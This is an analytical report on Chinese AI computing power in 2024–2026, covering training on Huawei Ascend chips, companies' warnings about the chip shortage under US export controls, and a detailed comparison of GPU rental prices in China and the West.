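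Running a finished model on Chinese chips is much easier than training one on them, because a fault interrupts only some users and the chips don't have to calculate changes to the model's parameters.

Reports that a model works "on Ascend" often cover only inference. For example, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips. Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying its own operations have proved that Ascend can run models to the highest standard. Chu writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but outsiders can now test the code themselves.

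Blablová and Rahman examined 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first of them reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was Spark 3.5, which the speech-recognition company iFLYTEK released in January 2024.

Software is part of the reason. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is 12 years older than CANN, Huawei's equivalent, and most AI researchers learned their trade on it. Developers complain that CANN crashes often and is poorly documented. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFLYTEK to help convert their training code to CANN.

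In 2025, rumours spread on social media that DeepSeek was training its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. In August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried this with encouragement from Chinese officials but could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

Other companies had more success with less demanding jobs. Ant Group, the payments company, trained its Ling model on a mixture of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips, according to Hugging Face. Baidu used more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips to continue pre-training an existing model. In January 2026 Zhipu, a Beijing start-up also known as Z.AI, said it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend chips. Image generators usually need far less computing power than leading language models.

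The most detailed evidence comes from a project in Shenzhen that included Huawei. The team post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. According to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, the chips reached only 11.67% utilisation with publicly available settings. The team raised this to 34.22% by dividing the work differently among the chips and rewriting the slowest code, partly with the help of an AI agent. That increase would shorten a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 of these chips from 22 months to seven and a half.

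The researchers found that communication took 52.2% of the measured time, but traffic between experts took only 7.6%. The low figure for expert traffic fits a rule in *DeepSeek-V4* that each gigabyte per second of link speed can hide the expert traffic for 6.1 teraFLOP/s of calculation. By that rule, a 910C would need about 120 gigabytes per second, and its specified link speed is several times that. Most of the communication time went on combining partial results from different chips and passing data from one group of layers to the next.

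V4's attention was a separate problem, taking about a quarter of the time the chips spent on work other than communication. Their arithmetic units were mostly idle during this time because the chips were gathering scattered pieces of data. A design that saves a lot of arithmetic can therefore save much less time on Ascend.

At 34% utilisation, a 910C does about 257 trillion useful operations a second, three quarters of what DeepSeek got from each H800 when it trained V3. If that speed held on a larger cluster, 10,000 of these chips could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about six weeks. But the Shenzhen project is weak evidence that it would hold, because the team was teaching a finished model to solve scheduling and logistics problems, using specialised documents and about 10,000 worked examples. Pre-training would need many more chips to work together for much longer.

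DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), which cites the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, identifies the chip as the Ascend 950 and the target year as 2027. Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, reports that DeepSeek is also trying to influence the design of Huawei's future chips.

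The timetable depends on Huawei's deliveries. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he expected the first training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. That date is hard to reconcile with the waits of more than a year that buyers such as DeepSeek faced in November, unless Huawei gives DeepSeek priority.

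### What the companies say about the shortage

In November 2026, days after Washington restricted overseas renting, two of China's largest technology companies warned investors about the effects. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that reduced access to advanced computing power could make a future Hunyuan model take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he added, according to Kok and colleagues. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target for building data centres.

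Later accounts made these warnings sound firmer. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent's next model "would be delayed", whereas Lau had said that a future generation might be delayed. It adds that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028.

The start-ups have fewer options. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents its training chips and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). It normally releases a major model every six months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company would expect to need 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

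The training-time formula gives a rough idea of how much computing power Moonshot stands to lose if its six months of work double to twelve. If training takes up all six months, Moonshot would keep half its computing power. If training takes only three of the six months and the other work takes as long as before, training would stretch to nine months, and Moonshot would keep only a third.

Zhipu is already behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One of The Business Times' sources partly blamed the delay on American labs' increasingly effective measures against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger one's answers. The source said the new chip rule could now push the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a reworked model with 750 billion parameters,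 and said it matched models three or four times as large.

The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why Zhipu missed a November release, although the shortage that predated it may have contributed.

All these companies have reasons to stress the shortage. Blaming foreign restrictions for a late model or slower growth is easier than admitting a management mistake. Chinese companies also want Beijing to let in more Nvidia chips, and evidence of delays helps their case. But Tencent and Alibaba were speaking to shareholders, who may sell when they hear of delays. Alibaba also designs its own AI chips and sells cloud services, so admitting it may build less could send customers elsewhere.

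DeepSeek has its own incentives to praise Huawei's Ascend chips. The praise pleases a government that wants companies to buy Chinese chips, and it reassures DeepSeek's investors that there is a promising alternative to Nvidia. Published code supports DeepSeek's statements about inference on Ascend, but its statements about training still describe plans.

What the companies spend is harder to explain away, such as Tencent's reported advance of about $2.1 billion to Oracle.

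## What a rented chip costs in China and in the West

The A100 servers that the Financial Times priced in September 2024 were 40% cheaper to rent in China than in the West, although a shortage like the one Chinese companies describe would normally push rents up. Rents have changed a great deal since then, and by late 2026 the difference depended on the chip.

### From yuan per month to dollars per hour

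Chinese providers usually quote a monthly rent in yuan for a server with eight chips, while Western providers quote dollars per chip per hour. An average month has 730 hours, so an eight-chip server provides 5,840 chip-hours. A monthly rent of 75,000 yuan divided by 5,840 is 12.84 yuan per chip-hour, or $1.77 at the early 2025 exchange rate of about 7.25 yuan to the dollar.

Because the yuan has risen, each price has to be converted at the exchange rate for its date. A dollar bought 6.83 yuan in April 2026 (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026, *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China*) and about 6.77 in July, based on a conversion in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). At the July rate, the same 75,000 yuan is $1.90, or 7% more.

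Some Chinese sources use a 30-day month to calculate hourly rents. Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), best known for its metal prices, began publishing daily chip rents in July 2026. SMM's *NVIDIA GPU 부족으로 전대 물결 촉발, 분산 자원 통합이 주류로 부상* (2026) converts a monthly rent of 75,500 yuan for an H800 server to 13.11 yuan per card-hour, which implies 5,760 card-hours a month, or eight cards for 30 days. SMM's hourly figures are therefore 1.4% higher than the method used here would give.

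### Rents since 2024

The table uses 7.1 yuan to the dollar for October 2025 and 6.77 for every date from July 2026 on.

| Date | Chip | Chinese rent for eight chips | China ($ per card-hour) | West ($ per card-hour) | Type of Western price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | A100 | $6 an hour | 0.75 | 1.25 | US cloud providers |
| Early 2025 | H100 | 75,000 yuan a month | 1.77 | | |
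| October 2025 | H100 | 50,000–60,000 yuan a month | 1.21–1.45 | 1.70 | one-year contracts |
| April 2026 | H100 | 80,000–90,000 yuan a month with rack costs | 2.01–2.26 | 2.35 | one-year contracts in March |
| April 2026 | B300 | up to 190,000 yuan a month | 4.76 | | |
| July 2026 | H100 | 75,000–80,000 yuan a month | 1.90–2.02 | | |
| August 2026 | H100 | 76,000 yuan a month | 1.92 | 3.85 | one provider's list price |
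| August 2026 | H200 | 140,000 yuan a month | 3.54 | 4.50 | one provider's list price |
| November 2026 | H100 | 96,000 yuan a month | 2.43 | 2.74 paid, 3.53 advertised | mid-October |
| 20 November 2026 | SMM index of several chips | 16.535 yuan per card-hour | 2.44 | | |

The A100 prices of 2024 came from four small Chinese providers. Tom's Hardware reported that Alibaba and ByteDance charged two to four times as much, and that their discounts only lowered their prices to match those of Amazon's cloud business. A Chinese customer who wanted a large, established provider therefore saved little or nothing.

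H100 rents in China fell steeply before they rose. Jacobs reports in *China's AI craze has led to empty data centers* that a server cost 75,000 yuan a month by early 2025, down from a peak of about 180,000 ($4.30 per card-hour). The figures come from an investigation by Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review, which AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) also summarised. Rents kept falling that year. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cites a source at a Chinese server company who put the typical rent before the recovery at 50,000 to 60,000 yuan, with occasional lows of 40,000 to 50,000.

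American rents started rising at about the same time. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from a low of $1.70 per card-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). By then, when SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half had sold out.

The Chinese market also tightened. In July 2026 two buyers each wanted 128 H100 servers, and a provider told SMM that no single supplier could deliver that many as one cluster, according to SMM's *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* (2026). SMM suspected that some of this demand was not real. The rent for an H100 server in the region around Beijing still rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, according to 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026).

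### Price rises at the cloud companies

After years of competing by cutting prices, China's large cloud companies began raising them in spring 2026, according to Caixin's *Alibaba, Tencent Hike Cloud Prices as AI Boom Drives Up Hardware Costs* (2026). Alibaba raised the prices of its AI computing products by 5 to 34% from 18 April, including those that use its own Zhenwu 810E chip. Baidu announced rises of about 5 to 30%. Tencent raised its list prices for AI computing by 5% from 9 May, and had already raised the charge for using two of its Hunyuan models by more than 400%. JD Cloud promised to hold the prices of its core products, according to TrendForce.

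Western companies also raised their prices. Amazon raised the price of servers for training large models by 15% in January. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, raised its hourly prices on 1 October, from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $4.50 to $5.40 for an H200, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Because rents rose in both China and the West, the size of the discount can't be worked out from the Chinese increases alone.

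### Asking prices, paid prices and contracts

Many published rents are asking prices. In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 per card-hour in one index, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two samples cover different providers and days, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much customers save by negotiating. November's Chinese rent of $2.43 is 11% below the average for completed rentals but 31% below the advertised median.

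Advertised prices also react slowly. SemiAnalysis explains that providers of short-term rentals keep their price fixed until nearly all their chips are rented or too many are idle. A posted price can therefore stay low for weeks even when no chips are left to rent at that price.

Chinese quotations, too, can differ from what customers pay. In July 2026 suppliers asked 75,000 to 80,000 yuan for an H100 server, while one regional operator offered only 65,000 to 68,000. Suppliers mostly turned such offers down, so the asking price was probably closer to what customers paid. Asking prices were probably a poorer guide for servers with the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Providers asked 6,800 to 8,800 yuan a month, and one told SMM it had accepted 7,000 because it had "no choice".

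The length of a contract and the date of signing can matter more than the country. In 2026, Western customers paid or faced at least four very different prices for a B200:

| Price for one B200 | $ per card-hour |
| --- | --- |
| Existing contract of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for others | 2.63 |
| SemiAnalysis index in April, combining spot and contract prices | 3.68 |
| Nebius' list price before October | 7.15 |
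| Amazon's spot price in spring, for capacity it can take back | 14.00 |

Baseten's provider told it the rent would rise to $5.10 when the contract came up for renewal in October, according to 钛媒体's *算力租赁概念拉升，东方国信20cm涨停*. The April index comes from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The Chinese discount can appear large or nonexistent, depending on which Western price is used for comparison.

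Whether rents appear to rise or fall can depend on the measure. SemiAnalysis found that prices for one-year H100 contracts rose throughout the first quarter of 2026. But the venture capital firm a16z found that H100 rents fell as much as 23% below their January level in the same quarter, according to 快科技's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026).

### Tax, rack space and services

Chinese rental prices often include 13% value-added tax. For example, SMM (2026) includes it in its standard price for a monthly A100 lease. American prices normally leave out sales tax, and a Chinese company can usually deduct the value-added tax it pays on rent from the tax it owes on its own sales. Removing the tax from Chinese prices makes the chips look cheaper to rent.

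SMM's standard lease covers less than a Western cloud price usually does. It is for a bare server and includes electricity for the chips, storage inside the server and an internet connection. The customer pays separately for hosting, maintenance and software, and for some Chinese servers also for the network that links them. A Western cloud price usually includes the data-centre space and often some support.

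TrendForce's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of rack space. Its sources said H100 rents had risen 20 to 30% since October 2025. A server that rented for 50,000 to 60,000 yuan a month before the rise would then rent for about 69,000, taking midpoints, but the April rent "including rack costs" was 80,000 to 90,000. The rack would account for the difference of about 16,000 yuan a month, unless the sources were describing different servers. The June rent of 65,000 yuan around Beijing fits this estimate if it excludes the rack.

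### What the SMM index measures

SMM launched its composite index in September 2026 because quotations for different chips and contracts were hard to compare. The index stood at 16.535 yuan per card-hour on 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026).

SMM expresses its index in H100 units, but the index combines rents for the H100, A100, H20, RTX 4090 and Huawei's Ascend 910B after converting each chip to a standard unit. SMM (2026) warns that the result is not the transaction price of any individual chip.

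These chips have very different markets. SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* reported that Huawei's 910B2 rented for 13,500 yuan a month in July and described a buyer's market. If that was the price of an eight-chip server, and each chip equals 0.34 of an H100, the same computing power cost about half as much on Huawei's chips as on H100s. A change in the mix of chips could therefore move the index even if every rent stayed the same.

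In November the index happened to be close to actual H100 rents. Over SMM's 30-day month, 16.535 yuan per card-hour comes to about 95,000 yuan a month for a server, compared with the 96,000 reported around Beijing.

The best-known American index, which the New York start-up Silicon Data publishes on Bloomberg terminals, covers only H100 rentals. The exchange operator CME plans to sell futures based on it, but an extended review by the US regulator has delayed them until 2027. Silicon Data also tracks newer chips. According to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, it found that spot rents for the B200 rose 28% between May and November 2026, far more than those for the H100 and A100, a difference that an index mixing old and new chips would hide.

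### How much of the H100 discount is real

The A100 discount of September 2024 is well established for small providers. Both prices are from the same time and for the same eight-chip A100 server, and tax or rack costs could hardly account for a 40% difference.

The size of the H100 discount depends on what the Chinese rent includes. The next table adjusts November's rent of 96,000 yuan for tax and for a rack at 16,000 yuan a month, and compares it with the $2.74 that Western customers paid in October.

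| If the Chinese rent | Comparable rent ($ per card-hour) | Difference from $2.74 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| needs no adjustment | 2.43 | 11% lower |
| includes tax | 2.15 | 22% lower |
| leaves out the rack | 2.83 | 3% higher |
| includes tax and leaves out the rack | 2.51 | 9% lower |

A modest discount is therefore more likely than not, but there may be none. The same is true for October 2025, when unadjusted Chinese rents were 15 to 29% below the American contract price of $1.70. Adding 16,000 yuan for the rack would bring them to between $1.59 and $1.83, a range that includes the American price.

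April 2026 is a better comparison, because the Chinese rent did include the rack. At $2.01 to $2.26, it was 4 to 15% below the American average for one-year contracts. But it was still within the range of $2.00 to $2.70 that SemiAnalysis gives for the middle half of the American market in March. If the Chinese rents included tax, the discount before tax was 15 to 24%.

No comparable figure exists for American contracts in early 2025. They must have cost more than $1.70, since SemiAnalysis describes that price as a later low, but this is too vague to compare with China's $1.77.

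### The H200 and the B300

In August 2026 a Chinese provider was asking 140,000 yuan a month for an H200 server, up from between 120,000 and 135,000 shortly before, according to SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026). This works out to $3.54 per card-hour, still 21% below Nebius' list price. An H100 in China was 50% below Nebius' list price that month, so the apparent discount on the H200 was less than half as large.

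Comparing the two chips within each country avoids currency conversion and most of the tax problem. An H200 cost 84% more to rent than an H100 in China but only 17% more at Nebius. At Nebius' ratio, the Chinese H200 server would have rented for about 89,000 yuan.

Whether the Chinese rent was still at a discount depends on what Western customers actually paid for an H200, which can be roughly estimated from H100 prices. The H100 transaction index was about $2.62 in mid-September, or 68% of Nebius' list price at the time. If H200 customers got the same reduction, they paid about $3.06, and the Chinese rent was 16% higher. Without tax, the Chinese rent would be $3.13, almost the same as the estimated Western price.

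The discount on the H200 had therefore probably disappeared by August. This conclusion assumes that Western customers paid less than the list price, but providers may have had little reason to negotiate, since Western H200 rents rose 143% between January and October, according to a16z. If Western customers paid the full list price, a discount of about a fifth remained.

The B300 comparison gives a similar result. In April 2026 Chinese companies paid up to 190,000 yuan a month for a B300 server on a one-year contract, or $4.76 per card-hour, according to Pan and colleagues. SemiAnalysis' April index put the B200 at $3.68 per card-hour, and Nebius listed the B300 at 10% more than the B200, which suggests a Western B300 rent of about $4.04. The highest Chinese rent was 18% above that, or 4% above it when tax is excluded from the Chinese price. Buying a B300 server cost nearly twice as much in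 China, about $1 million compared with $550,000 in the United States.

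## Why scarce chips can rent for less in China

Ryan McMorrow and Eleanor Olcott, the Financial Times journalists who found the cheap A100 servers in 2024, took the low rents as a sign of "plentiful supply of Nvidia chips in China" and of successful evasion of the export controls. Low (2024) reposted that passage in *Nvidia's AI Chips Are Cheaper In China Than the US*. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* repeated the prices and described "gaping holes" in the American effort.

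The argument is that chips must be plentiful in China because they rent for less there than in the West. If so, the export controls do not bind, meaning that Chinese companies would have about as many chips, and about as good ones, without the controls.

Chips rent for less in only part of the Chinese market. In 2024, Alibaba's and ByteDance's prices worked out to $12 to $24 an hour for an eight-chip server, more than the $10 that American providers charged. By 2026 the discount on H100s was small or absent, and Chinese companies paid about as much as Western ones for the newer B300.

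Low rents show that the supply of chips is large compared with demand, not that chips are plentiful. Houses can be cheap in a town with few of them if people are moving away. China had far fewer chips than the United States in 2024, but rents there could still fall if customers wanted even fewer chips than were available.

Even if A100s really were abundant in China, that would not show that the export controls had failed. By ChinaTalk's count, China had legally imported 319,000 A100s and A800s, so the cheap servers need not have contained smuggled chips. The H100 is different because Washington restricted it before Nvidia began shipping it. TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024) reported that small Chinese cloud companies had H100s too, so the Financial Times was right that restricted chips were getting through. But controls can still limit China's supply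 of chips even if some are smuggled in.

### The building boom of 2023 and 2024

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Chinese companies and local governments rushed to build AI data centres. They put 791 projects out to tender in the first half of 2024, five times as many as a year earlier, according to Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025). Many of these projects had no customers lined up. A 36Kr article, published in translation by KrASIA, explains that Chinese developers tended to build first and look for uses later, while foreign companies more often built for clients who had already asked.

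Local officials had their own reason to build data centres, which raise a province's investment and output figures even if few people use them. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published by an Australian think tank, describes provinces competing for projects with subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rents. Xi Jinping eventually asked in public whether every province had to develop AI and computing power.

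A data centre took one to two years to build, and demand changed in the meantime. Open-weight models improved, so fewer companies saw a reason to train their own from scratch. Lee Kai-fu, founder of the start-up 01.AI, said his company would stop pursuing very large models. Use of finished models had not yet grown enough to replace the lost demand for training. By 2024 some owners had A100 chips still in their boxes.

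### Where the 80% figure comes from

The best-known figure for this glut is that up to 80% of China's new computing capacity stood unused, which is a maximum rather than a national average. Most English-speaking readers learned of it from Caiwei Chen's March 2025 investigation for MIT Technology Review. Chen attributed the figure to two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, but did not explain how either had measured it. The 36Kr article that KrASIA translated describes an oversupply but gives no percentage.

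Other estimates of unused capacity are lower or cover fewer sites. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put the utilisation of China's computing power at 30%, according to Wallstreetcn. The Strategist gives 20 to 30% for some centres in western China. At 20% utilisation, 80% of a centre's capacity is unused, so the famous 80% figure may describe the emptiest sites.

These percentages may not measure the same thing. A chip can be unused because nobody has installed it, because nobody has rented it, or because the customer who rented it isn't running anything on it. Wallstreetcn compares Wu's 30% with the 32 to 36% that OpenAI reportedly achieved when it trained GPT-4, but OpenAI's figure is a percentage of the chips' peak speed, not of the time they were busy.

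The surplus was real, though its size is uncertain. Sixth Tone reported that China's planning commission aimed to get at least 60% of the country's data centres online by the end of the year. The government also ruled out new large centres in cities where existing ones ran below 50%. Light Reading reported in *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) that operators had overestimated demand and often lacked the skills to run complex AI jobs.

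### Why owners accept low rents

Once an owner has bought a chip, renting it out for more than the running cost is better than leaving it idle, whatever the purchase price was. Electricity for an A100 costs at most about 10 cents an hour at Chinese prices, so even after paying for staff and repairs, an owner gains by accepting the 75 cents an hour that small providers charged in 2024.

The same rent may be too low to justify buying the chip. According to Wallstreetcn, an A100 once cost nearly 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000. An owner who rented it out half the time for four years would need to charge 80 cents an hour just to recover that price. A glut can therefore push rents below the full cost of supplying chips for as long as the surplus lasts. Few people will buy more chips to rent out at those prices.

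The glut caused only part of the fall in Chinese rents. KrASIA quotes an industry veteran who says that a chip's rent normally falls about 80% over five years. At a steady rate, that would be about 24% over the ten months in which Chinese H100 rents fell by about half. Some customers were also waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. But both effects also lowered rents in the West, so they do little to explain why rents were lower in China.

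### Surplus and shortage at once

Overbuilding alone would not explain why Chinese companies also complained of a shortage. Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November 2026 that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Zheng blamed mismatches in chip type, time and place.

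The mismatch of type is partly about size. Some early Chinese centres had only a few dozen to a couple of hundred servers, according to Wallstreetcn, although their owners had chosen equipment meant for training large models. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from the Chinese state research institute CAICT, says that pre-training a large model takes a cluster of about 10,000 chips, and recommends smaller centres, with the computing power of about 100 H100s, for inference and for adapting existing models.

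A chip can be hard to rent out even during a shortage. In July 2026, one operator struggled to find customers for Huawei's Ascend 910B2 at about 34 cents per card-hour, while the newer 910C was in short supply. According to SMM, interested companies wanted to add the 910B2 servers to clusters in their own data centres, but the servers were in the operator's centre and hard to move. SMM concluded that price was not the main problem, so an even lower rent might not have helped.

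Demand also varies with the time of day. Chips that serve chatbots are busy when people are awake and often idle at night. Lower prices during quiet hours would encourage customers to delay less urgent work until then, but Zheng pointed out that Chinese providers do not offer them.

Chinese data centres are often far from their customers because they were built where electricity is cheap. The Carnegie Endowment finds the largest groups of them in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, in northern and north-western China, where wind and solar farms produce more power than the grid can use. Most customers are in the east. Distance matters little for training, but it slows responses to users, and some remote areas lacked enough fibre-optic cable. A small remote centre can therefore be too small for training and too far from users for inference.

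Operators can fix some of this. CAICT reports that China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart at more than 95% of the speed of a single cluster. But that was a test by a telecoms company with its own network. Joining a hundred small centres with different owners and different chips would be much harder.

Demand can also change to suit the chips. A centre in the small city of Lichuan was more than 80% full within three months of offering DeepSeek's models in 2025. Lichuan is hardly typical, since CAICT chose it as a showcase project, but it shows that a small centre can fill up once people want to run models that are already trained.

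### Small sellers and large clouds

Small companies rented out the cheapest A100s. A small provider may go out of business, respond slowly to faults or protect data poorly. If its chips are smuggled, it may also struggle to get repairs and spare parts. Part of the discount therefore reflects worse service. Tom's Hardware reported that the large Chinese clouds were no cheaper than Amazon.

But smuggling cannot make chips cheap in the long run. A smuggler has to pay middlemen and cover the risk of seizure, so smuggled chips usually cost more than legal ones. They rent cheaply only if customers distrust them, or if the owner bought too many and has to accept whatever customers will pay.

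### Customers with less to spend

How much customers will pay to rent a chip depends on how much they can earn with it. In the United States, a few fast-growing companies bid against one another. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion one quarter later, and this growth helped push up rents.

Chinese customers had less to spend in 2024. KrASIA reports that they moved from renting many servers on yearly contracts to renting a few chips for a few hours. That fits the low rents that year, and it means chips could be cheap to rent even when they were scarce.

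The difference still mattered for smaller customers in 2026. 高泽 (2026), in *AI淘金潮下，算力租赁到底有多赚钱？*, interviewed Wang Yan, whose company rents computing power to university researchers. Wang's profit margin on AI chips was only 5 to 10%, because chip prices had risen faster than the rents his customers could pay. ByteDance and Tencent can afford far more, but they mostly want large clusters rather than the small lots in these price quotations.

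### Subsidies and electricity

Many Chinese cities give companies vouchers that pay part of their computing bill. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for these vouchers, according to 廉 (2026). That would rent about 350 H100s for a year at November 2026 prices. Hohhot reports AI computing capacity equal to about 120,000 H100s, so the vouchers would cover roughly 0.3% of it. The vouchers also cut the customer's bill after the provider has set its price, so they would not lower the quoted rents.

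Construction subsidies matter more than electricity subsidies, because they encouraged the overbuilding that pushed rents down. China's electricity subsidies of up to 50% for data centres with Chinese-made chips began only in November 2025, so they cannot explain why Nvidia chips were cheap to rent in 2024.

Cheap electricity is a real Chinese advantage, but it is too small to explain the discount. With cooling and other equipment, an H100 uses up to about 1.65 kilowatts. If electricity costs five cents less per kilowatt-hour, the saving is:

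1.65 kilowatts × $0.05 = about $0.08 per card-hour

In 2024, A100s rented for 50 cents an hour less in China, and an A100 draws less power than an H100. Electricity could have explained the whole difference only if it were at least 30 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper in China, which is more than most data centres pay in total. An electricity saving of eight cents an hour would be about a quarter of the 31-cent difference between Chinese and Western H100 rents in late 2026, before any adjustment for tax or rack space.

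### Why the prices did not level out

A price difference normally shrinks when customers can switch to the cheaper supplier. An American company could rent a cheap server in China, but it would have to trust an unfamiliar provider with its data and accept a slower connection. It might also break the law, since American export rules forbid companies from knowingly using illegally exported goods.

Chinese customers, by contrast, could legally rent in Malaysia or Japan until November 2026. If domestic rents rose well above foreign ones, large companies could go abroad, which limited the increase. But almost nothing drew foreign customers in when Chinese rents fell. The barriers therefore allowed the discount to last, though they did not cause it.

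The export controls may even have helped lower rents for small lots of chips. Because Chinese companies could not buy the best chips at home, ByteDance and Alibaba took some of their largest training jobs to South-East Asia, which removed some of the richest customers from the domestic market. Smugglers also have reason to split chips into small shipments that attract less attention, which leaves many small owners competing for the remaining customers.

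### Eight chips and 50,000 linked chips

Chinese rents are usually for a server with eight chips, which is enough to run many models or adapt a small one. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take such a server about 5,000 years. A lab could not do the run on 6,250 cheap servers, or 50,000 chips, rented from hundreds of small providers, because all the chips must be on one fast network.

A lab cannot tell from a low rent for one server whether it can get a cluster. In July 2026, H100 servers in China still rented for about as much as in the West, or less, even though reportedly no single Chinese supplier could deliver 1,024 linked H100s. Price indexes don't reflect a shortage of clusters either, because they record only what is for sale.

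The American market was very different. In November 2026 SpaceX was looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic had decided to stop renting, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%*. SpaceX asked about $5 per card-hour for delivery in early 2027. The comparison is inexact because ByteDance and other large Chinese companies have clusters that never reach the open rental market, but a start-up such as Moonshot AI depends on what it can rent.

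SpaceX's price was about 23% below the going rate for an H200, so the going rate must have been about $6.50. That is almost twice what a Chinese provider asked in August. If Chinese rents did not rise as fast in the autumn, H200s were again cheaper to rent in China.

### Two markets within the West

In early December, SemiAnalysis reported that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips had fallen 10% in November. It was the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to new supply, not weaker demand. For most of the year, cloud companies had committed nearly all their new chips to five-year contracts, leaving few for customers who wanted shorter terms.

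The American rule on remote access took chips away from Chinese companies, which added to the new supply and helped make chips cheaper for everyone else. Data centres with about 300 megawatts of chips had to look for new tenants. That is enough electricity for up to about 170,000 B300s, or roughly 430,000 H100-equivalents.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips and trains its own Grok models, replied that the average hid two separate markets. He said rents were still rising steeply for large clusters with fast networks but falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips without fast links, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reported that Musk had made a similar remark on 28 November.

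Musk has a commercial interest in high rents for large clusters, and the other evidence is mixed. SpaceX had been charging small customers more per chip than large ones, but it had recently cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 per card-hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers paid. It was also offering its 50,000 H200s below the going rate, and 华尔街见闻 reports that buyers could negotiate for 20,000 GB300s for delivery in February 2027.

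A large cluster therefore does not always cost more per chip. But if Musk is right about the direction of prices, small lots can become cheaper while large clusters become more expensive, even in the same country and month. Falling rents for Chinese servers would then not be evidence that Chinese labs can train large models more easily.

### From glut to shortage

The best explanation for the discounts of 2024 and 2025 is the glut, which led owners to take whatever rent they could get. It fits the timing, the unopened chips and the government's efforts to fill empty centres. Weak demand made the glut worse, and the small providers' poorer service probably explains part of the A100 discount.

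By 2026 most of the surplus of Nvidia chips was gone. 高 describes a seller's market in which customers queue for the best chips and must sign one- to three-year contracts. In 2024 the owner of an H100 centre could expect to need more than five years to recover the investment. In 2026, owners who had bought chips cheaply during the glut expected to recover theirs in about two.

高 also cites CAICT figures that Chinese demand for AI computing power grew 417% in a year while supply grew 128%. An executive at Tencent's cloud business gave a similar ratio at the November conference, but he may have been using the same data. Even growth this fast can leave some capacity unused. If 30% of capacity was in use at the start of the year, 68% would be in use at the end. Rents for good chips can therefore rise while many less useful chips sit idle.

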